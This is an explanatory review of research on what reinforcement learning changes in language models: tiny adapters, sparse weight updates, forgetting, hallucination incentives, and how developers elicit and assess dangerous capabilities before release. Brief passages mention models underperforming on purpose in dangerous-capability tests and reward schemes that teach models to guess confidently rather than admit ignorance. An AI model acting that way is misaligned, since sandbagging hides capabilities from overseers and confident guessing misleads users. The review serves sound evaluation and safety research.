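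Thinking Machines found that RL with rank-1 adapters matched full-parameter RL for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the dataset contained more information than they could hold. *Tina* reports that LoRA also made a 1.5-billion-parameter model competitive with versions of the same base model trained with full-parameter RL.

The match fits the information argument but doesn't show that RL stored no facts, because even a rank-1 adapter has room for many. The one for Llama has about 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines uses an estimate of 2 bits per parameter, taken from earlier work on how much networks can memorise. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 400,000 birth dates.

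A much smaller adapter gives stronger evidence. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed TinyLoRA, which builds its changes from the strongest patterns already in each weight matrix and a few fixed random matrices. Training sets only the strength of each change, and many layers can share the same strengths. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with this method:

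| Trained parameters | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough for at most 13 birth dates. RL can't have stored much new mathematics in that space, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers. The comparison with SFT is less clear because SFT used answers from outside the model, which means the source of the text differed as well as the training method.

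The starting score of 76% may also exaggerate the gain. For their other experiments, Morris and colleagues quote an earlier evaluation in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. Against that baseline, little of the improvement on this test would remain. On the average of six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full training raised it to 55.2%. Training those 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

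Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's greater exposure to similar problems in pretraining could explain this. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show how small an update could be for other subjects.

### Why a small update can have a large effect

An adapter acts on every token the model writes, so one slight change can improve many decisions. If a solution depends on 20 choices and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it solves the problem 36% of the time. If an adapter raises each probability to 99%, the success rate rises to 82%. The adapter could do this by adding a single number, about 1.65, to the log-odds of every correct choice.

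Unrelated facts don't share information in this way. Learning one person's birth date doesn't help with a stranger's, so 1,000 independent dates take about 15,200 bits to store. A general habit such as checking each step can take far fewer bits and still improve thousands of answers.

### What sparse weight changes mean

Even when RL can change every weight, it seems to leave most of them unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. RL had changed about 5 to 30% of the weights, while SFT had changed 85 to 94%. In two experiments, they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first run and performed at least as well.

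These percentages depend on rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it would take around 26 steps in the same direction to cause a visible change.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero training signal at each step, yet about 99% looked unchanged after rounding, a pattern called update sparsity. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes can accumulate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that most of this sparsity disappeared when they increased the step size. They argue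 that rounding is only part of the explanation, because separate RL runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions of the weights.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that longer training also changes more weights. Zhu and colleagues measured that the long ProRL run had changed about 62% of them.

The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Mukherjee and colleagues found that R1-Zero's training left 86% of the weights unchanged, but the other 14% of this 671-billion-parameter model is about 94 billion weights, which could hold far more than the 5.3 million bits that the rewards could supply. The TinyLoRA result is better evidence that RL can work without storing much, because TinyLoRA limits the total size of the change.

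### When RL teaches a model to write study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a system in which RL does help to put new facts into the weights. It has two kinds of training, one inside the other:

1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it.
2. SFT with a LoRA adapter trains a copy of the model on the notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
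4. The training program compares five sets of notes for each passage and trains the note-writing model to imitate the set that led to the best answers.

Zweiger and colleagues used a form of RFT for the last step because GRPO was unstable in this set-up. They used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the model's accuracy when it answers without the passage, after SFT on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

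| Material for SFT | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and notes from the model before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, with notes from the model after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, even though the passage contained the facts. A model can therefore train on a fact without learning to use it. Restating the facts in several ways seems to make them easier for the model to recall when answering questions.

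RL accounts for 7.3 of the 14.3 points that SEAL gained over the untrained model with one passage, but only 2.8 of 11.1 points with 200 passages. Some of this improvement may come from more detailed notes, since asking the model for longer notes also helped, but RL still added a similar amount on top.

SEAL is still subject to the limit on how much information a reward can carry. Choosing the best of five sets of notes conveys at most 2.3 bits, so the choices for 50 passages in each of two training rounds convey at most about 230 bits. That can be enough to teach the model to write better notes, but not to teach it the contents of hundreds of passages. The contents come from the passages themselves, and SFT on the notes stores them in the weights.

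The method is also slow, because testing each set of notes means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Every passage used in RL needs questions with known answers, so the model can't yet learn note-taking from unlabelled text alone. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

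## Does RL erase knowledge or make a model less truthful?

Training a model on something new can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but long runs and sequences of different tasks can still cause a lot. A model that has kept all its facts will still give more false answers if training teaches it to guess when it doesn't know, and the usual pass-or-fail reward encourages guessing.

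### Forgetting at equal performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on four tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and some with GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, programming and other abilities.

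At the same score on the new task, the RL models had kept more of their earlier abilities than the SFT models. The RL models' scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed during training, while the SFT models' scores fell substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

Comparing models at equal performance matters because a model that has learned little has also had little chance to forget. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained one model on the same mathematics problems with RL and with SFT. RL caused smaller losses in other subjects but also smaller gains in mathematics, so this result alone can't show that RL forgets less for the same amount of learning. They suspected that SFT damaged stored knowledge by changing the middle layers more. When they froze parts of the model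 to test this, scores improved on one knowledge benchmark and fell on others.

### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the new task:

KL(p₀ ‖ q) = average of log(p₀/q) over the base model's own answers

The formula for sharpening used the reverse version, which averages over the trained model's answers.

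To study this cheaply, the researchers trained a small network to tell even from odd handwritten digits by naming a digit. Any even digit counts as correct for a picture of a 4, so the task has many perfect solutions. Suppose the network starts with the probabilities in the top row:

| Response to a picture of a 4 | "4" | "8" | "9" (wrong) | Accuracy | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
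| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Nearby solution | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Distant solution | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99% | 2.74 |

For the nearby solution, the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7425) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2475) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43. The distant solution is just as accurate, but it has also replaced a correct answer with one that the network used to give less often.

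In this small network, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, which was measured by how well the network still recognised pictures of clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%, which is a strong relationship, but other causes may also contribute.

On-policy training tends towards nearby solutions because the model learns from answers it already gives. In the example, it tries "4" three times as often as "8" and gets a reward for both, so the reward doesn't favour switching between them. Discarding the wrong answers leaves 75% "4" and 25% "8". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. They also prove that a simplified form of RL ends at the closest perfect solution the model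 can represent. SFT moves the model towards whatever answers somebody has chosen, so if the labels call every even digit an 8, the model ends at the distant solution.

The researchers tested this explanation on the chemistry task with four training methods. The two that trained the model on its own newly generated answers caused less forgetting, whether or not the model also learned from wrong answers. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

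Real training doesn't fully match the proof, since long GRPO runs can lose rare correct solutions, as the overtraining experiments found.

### From mathematics to other subjects

RL on one subject can also improve a model's performance in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over four tests of each kind.

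| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

"Other reasoning" covers science, code, planning and medical questions. The last column includes conversation, following instructions and recognising false answers. The paper gives RL's average for other reasoning as 60.0%, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%. Across more than 20 public models, those trained with RL also transferred their gains better than those trained with SFT.

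Answer format probably affects these figures. The base model scored 10.7% on the planning test, while every trained version scored at least 65%. Mathematics training is unlikely to have produced such a large jump by improving planning alone. The SFT model scored 2.3% on the test of recognising false answers, far below what guessing should achieve, so the model may often have failed to give a readable answer. RL clearly did less harm than SFT, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the harm from SFT was lost knowledge.

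### More forgetting in longer training

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for RL in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They measured accuracy on each task right after training on it and again at the end, and also ran 11 outside tests.

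| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Right after each task | After all five tasks | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| Their new RL method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO lost about 11 points on the tasks it had learned, half as much as SFT, and about six points on the outside tests. Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is a good guide only if the old tasks resemble it. A model can stay close to its earlier behaviour on financial charts while its behaviour on navigation changes a lot. They prove that KL divergence on an old task limits the loss on that task:

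loss ≤ reward range × √(answer length × KL per token / 2)

This guarantee is very loose. For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards from 0 to 1, guaranteeing a loss below 10 points would require a KL divergence of 0.00002 per token. But the guarantee shows where to measure the change. The paper's new method limits further movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it prevented nearly all the forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes forgetting during fine-tuning to drift on the pretraining data, and found that mixing in text generated by the model itself greatly reduced forgetting. Most of those experiments used very small models.

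Forgetting can also happen within a single RL run. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a long run on software repair in which the model stopped practising some tasks before step 350. Between steps 350 and 500, its average reward on those tasks fell by about ten points, and the share it solved in all four attempts fell from about 87% to 70%. The ordinary training statistics couldn't show this drop because they covered only the tasks still in use.

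Part of that loss came from outputs that broke the required format or ran too long. On one of the three task collections, such rollouts rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each received a reward of −1. If a success earns 1, those 25 extra failures explain about four of the ten points. Luo and colleagues also cite work by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which RL restored abilities that SFT had damaged. A pass-or-fail reward is unlikely to have supplied enough information to relearn those abilities, so SFT had probably made them harder to use without erasing them from the weights.

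### Do reasoning models state more falsehoods?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that RL for reasoning makes hallucinations much more common. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, find that it depends on the training sequence. Both compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and their results point in opposite directions:

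| Test | Measured by | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA (similar questions in Chinese) | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval (which of two answers is true) | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |

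These results can all be right. R1 may recall slightly more facts than V3, as the earlier recall experiments suggest, and still be more likely to reach a popular misconception through its reasoning. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that only V3 had answered correctly and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. But as in the recall experiments, comparing V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

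The rest of Li and Ng's evidence is weaker. Four of their six pairs compare an ordinary model with a distilled one, which was not itself trained with RL. One distilled model scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing should give 50%. This suggests that the scoring program often failed to parse the model's answers.

Yao and colleagues found small gains in factual accuracy for all four models trained with SFT and then RL, although for one they only compared the same model with reasoning on and off. Models trained by RL directly from a base model mostly got worse. On TriviaQA, one fell from 64.1% to 58.5% and another from 45.4% to 15.5%. These models often repeated the same flawed reasoning or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning, so the 30-point fall is poor evidence that RL erased facts. Accuracy also can't show whether a model became less truthful, because a false answer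 and "I don't know" both count as failures.

### Why guessing pays

Some hallucinations start in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a base model should get many facts wrong if those facts follow no pattern and are rare in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. They argue that later training doesn't teach models to admit uncertainty because of how answers are scored.

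Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With no penalty, t is zero, and any guess that might be right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if 30% sure | If 60% sure | If 95% sure | Worth answering if |
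|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | always |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | more than 50% sure |
| 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 | more than 90% sure |

The same incentive operates in GRPO. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, two are "I don't know" and five are wrong. A right-or-wrong reward gives the correct guess an advantage of +2.65 and all the others −0.38, so the update makes honesty and error less likely to the same degree. "I don't know" can never earn a positive advantage under this reward, but a lucky guess can. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one, the advantages change:

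| Group of eight rollouts | Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 2 "I don't know", 5 wrong | Right or wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 2 "I don't know", 5 wrong | Three levels | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 correct, 2 "I don't know", 1 wrong | Three levels | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The three-level reward encourages "I don't know" when the model is usually wrong and discourages it when the model is usually right. *TruthRL* (2025) tested both rewards and found that models trained with the right-or-wrong reward quickly almost stopped admitting ignorance, while those trained with the three-level reward continued to do so.

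Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same effect with unanswerable questions, such as how many words a speech should contain when we aren't told how fast the speaker talks. They trained four models by RL on ordinary mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Training reduced how often the models gave this reply to unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80%. After training, three of the four gave it on 1% or less of a set of unanswerable word problems.

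Current models do much better than earlier ones on a test that penalises guessing. AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, which means it answered about 22% wrongly and gave no definite answer to about 10%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it still guessed wrong about two-thirds of the time. These products differ in much more than RL, but their scores show that extensive RL doesn't have to make a model less truthful overall.

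A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much if it declines nearly every question it can't answer. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate, 1%, had only about a billion parameters.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for admitting ignorance. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a value r, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions with GRPO:

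| Reward for "I don't know" | Chance needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, option not offered | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

With the highest reward, wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, but the model also stopped answering many questions that it could have answered correctly. When it did answer, it was right 82% of the time. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

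With the same reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know", a weaker model, Granite-3.3-2B, gave that response to every question. It had been right 46.8% of the time, so always answering would have earned an average of −0.06, compared with 0.3 for never answering. Qwen would have earned 0.35 by always answering, which may be why it didn't do the same. On open-ended mathematics problems, however, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers before RL, so GRPO almost never had an example to reinforce and the rate stayed at zero. SFT on examples of admitting ignorance taught the model to say it, but reduced the number of correct answers.

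Shi, Zhao and Song instead replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then correctly refused 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary RL. Compared with ordinary RL, its accuracy was lower on GSM8K (85% instead of 90%) and the same on MATH-500. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but that test doesn't show how many answerable ones it would refuse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing from the same mixture.

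Training can also reward true statements within the reasoning. Li and Ng used a program to check each sentence against supporting documents, and adjusted the training signal for sentences that the documents confirmed or contradicted. Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its mathematics scores also improved. The method requires reliable documents for the training questions.

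*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tried to train a model without outside information. The model invents tasks that it considers possible or impossible for itself, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so seven matching judgements out of eight give a reward of 0.875. After 25 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a test of whether its judgements were consistent had risen from 33.6% to 43.1%. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. The abstract reports these increases relative to the starting scores, as gains of 28% and 12%.

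The outside test suggests that the model got somewhat better at recognising unanswerable questions. But the reward measures only agreement, so a model that is consistently wrong about its abilities can still receive the full reward. During training, the models also began to write tasks whose wording made agreement easy, and Kale and Dhami had to filter these out.

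## What does this mean for judging what a model can do?

People who test language models can wrongly take a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability, or a higher score after RL as proof that training created a new one. These mistakes are most serious when a developer has to decide whether a model could help somebody cause great harm. The first makes the model look safer than it is, and the second can lead the developer to overlook an earlier version that could already do the same thing with more attempts.

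A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with ability. It may put a correct answer outside the text that the extractor searches, run out of tokens or refuse to answer. It may also succeed too rarely for a small sample to include a success. After RL, for example, models recalled facts that they had missed in 128 earlier attempts. Sometimes the test itself is broken. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, mainly reports pass rates from its pre-release tests. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), an article by AISI researchers, lists software bugs among the limitations of these figures.

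### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a base model and its RL-trained version one attempt at each of the same 200 mathematics problems, then runs three checks.

| Step | Result | What the evaluator may conclude | What needs further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark both models with the test's usual extractor | 20 → 55% | The trained model scores higher under this extractor | Whether the answers improved or only moved |
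| Mark the same outputs with one extractor that accepts any clear layout | 44 → 55% | Layout accounts for 24 of the 35 points | Whether the other 11 points are more than chance |
| Sample 64 answers per problem from the base model | Pass@64 of 80% | The base model can produce the right final answer to most of the problems | Whether its reasoning is valid, and which problems it never solves |
| Repeat the single-attempt test on 200 new problems that neither model can have seen | 33 → 43% | A similar gain appears without leaked questions | Whether both scores fell because of earlier leaks or because the new problems are harder |

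The 11-point gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points if the evaluator treats the two scores as independent. Testing more problems, or making several attempts at each, would narrow the interval. The evaluator should also try other prompts on the base model, since a better prompt closed much of the gap in several earlier experiments.

The pass@64 result doesn't show whether RL taught the model to solve new problems. The base model failed 40 problems in all 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 110. Those 110 could include all of the 40 or none, so the evaluator has to compare the models problem by problem. Suppose the trained model solved six of the 40. After 64 failures, the base model's chance of solving a problem could still be as high as 4.6% per attempt, at 95% confidence, so the evaluator should sample many more answers to those six from the base model. If it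 keeps failing, testing each step of a solution separately, as Qu proposes, could show what it is missing.

To find out why both scores fell on the new problems, the evaluator could give both sets to a model whose training ended before either set came out. If that model also does worse on the new set, the new problems are probably harder. If it does equally well on both, leaked questions probably inflated the original scores.

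The evaluator can now report that RL taught the model to use the expected layout and made it about 10 points more accurate on this kind of problem. The results don't yet show that RL gave the model a new ability, or that either model can't solve the problems it failed.

### How evaluators look for dangerous abilities

Before releasing a model, the largest developers test it for dangerous abilities and compare the results with thresholds for stronger safeguards. They publish the outcome in a document called a system card. Because a model may fail a test it is able to pass, evaluators try to bring out its best performance. They also call this elicitation, although it often involves no training.

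AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists several elicitation techniques, including better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through many steps. The list does not include fine-tuning. According to research AISI cites, techniques like those listed can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

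A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), models solved about 8% of a set of hacking exercises only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. It is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks. More tokens don't always help. On a test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

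OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly calls its scores a "lower bound on potential capabilities". OpenAI's elicitation methods included scaffolding and prompting, but the card says that fine-tuning, more prompting or longer rollouts could bring out more capability.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about biology, and whether a model scores above or below experts can depend on how evaluators count those refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16. With refusals counted as wrong, it scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86% here (38 of 44).

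OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had not trained to refuse in the usual way, against its highest biological threshold. This version did slightly better than the standard one on two tests and slightly worse on another, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. But removing refusals does not fine-tune a model to do the task, so a helpful-only model can still fail because it has never practised combining the necessary steps.

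Anthropic also uses helpful-only versions. In July 2026 it reported that such a version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also checked for unwillingness, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). It had another model search 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort. The records came from two partly trained versions, the final model, and a helpful-only version.

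Even with these precautions, it can be hard to judge what a model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Some rules and company policies call for fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, and the examples include fine-tuning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune models on the capability under test. The reviewers wanted more detail, such as how much computing power the company would use. The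 amount could decide the result, as it did in the text puzzles where RL taught a rare behaviour only with more computing power.

### Allowing for later training

A test measures what a model can do at one moment, but the model's developer may keep training it. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train it too.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* said the company had to repeat the full assessment if either of two conditions was met. The first was an improvement on automated tests in risky subjects equivalent to at least four times more effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. The second was the accumulation of six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation. These conditions limit how out of date an assessment can become, but they don't set how far below a danger threshold a model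 must be. If better elicitation can be equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, a model's usable abilities could also change a lot within six months. The automated tests would detect this only if they used the new methods.

OpenAI's biological assessment of Astra gives scores and thresholds but no separate allowance for later training. The result closest to the highest threshold was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. That gap does not show how much training would close it, because two checkpoints with equal scores in the reachability experiments gained very different amounts from the same RL. A margin measured in points is therefore hard to justify without a training experiment. The wider "safety margin" that Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 referred instead to its safeguards against misuse for hacking.

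How evaluators should allow for later training depends on what RL does. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, evaluators can find the limits of what it could bring out by testing the base model hard enough. If the chance of success in one attempt is s, they need about 3/s attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. RL can make an ability with a success rate of 0.1% far more reliable, but detecting it beforehand would take about 3,000 attempts at each task. Evaluators also have to recognise a success, which is much harder for a long plan than for a program they can run.

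If RL can build new procedures, as it did in the experiment with rewriting rules, even thousands of attempts by the base model may not show what it could do after RL. To find out, evaluators have to train the model on related tasks and test it again. They also need several training runs with different budgets, because RL near the edge of a model's abilities often teaches a skill fully or not at all.

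The two cases also differ in who could bring out the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that people with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden ability, whereas teaching a missing one requires more information. It proposes measuring this information as

excess description length = bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model trains on it − bits the final model would need for the same answers

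Suppose 1,000 training questions each have two possible answers. The model starts by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and later gives each correct answer a probability of 99%, which lowers the loss to 0.0145 bits. If it makes this jump after 10 examples, the total excess over the final loss is 10 × (1 − 0.0145), or about 10 bits. If it needs 500 examples, the excess is about 493 bits. The first result suggests that the model already had nearly everything it needed, and the second suggests that training had to supply much more.

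Evaluators seldom know in advance whether a dangerous ability is hidden or missing, and Li and Liu argue that the training method doesn't settle the question. For the most serious risks, it therefore seems sensible both to sample the base model heavily and to test what further training adds. This matters most before a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't recall downloaded copies. Even then, a negative result wouldn't prove the model safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It also warned that methods for bringing out dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share, which makes it harder for outsiders to check an assessment.

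### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Another safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. If a model never learned the facts a task depends on, RL can't improve its recall of them, and pass-or-fail rewards are a very inefficient way to teach them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They searched by keyword for documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small language model to decide which flagged documents to keep in part of the training data.

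The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On a test of knowledge related to biological threats, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each answer separately. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times the resistance of methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. One such method quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which suggests that it had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

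The result has limits. The fine-tuning used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could do more. They expect a lack of good training material to hinder such an attacker more than a lack of computing power. Their models were also much weaker than current ones, and they tested them with multiple-choice questions about related but relatively harmless facts.

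Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. They could still read and reason, so documents or a search tool could supply the missing facts. Suppressing knowledge after pretraining made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering. But no defence O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with documents. A safety assessment of a filtered model should therefore include tests with documents and tools. If the information is easy to find, though, a person could also look it up without the model.

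Later experiments have tried to make filtering more precise or harder to undo:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. This did less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, it slowed learning of the removed subject by a factor of 7,000 in computing power, and the effect grew with model size.
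- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates unwanted knowledge in chosen weights. It removed the target knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, but it made training less efficient.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text and also inserted training steps that made such text less probable. A 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text as it did after filtering alone.

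The size of the effect varies with the data and the test. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a 33% reduction in accuracy on harmful questions, measured relative to random guessing. On a test where guessing gives 25%, a reduction of that size would lower a model's score from 55% to about 45%, leaving it with much of the knowledge.

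Filtering may also be less durable in models trained on biological data such as protein sequences. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well and selectively in protein models but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that useful signals may already be present in the model before fine-tuning. Apparently a model can use the related data that remains to infer some of what the filter removed.

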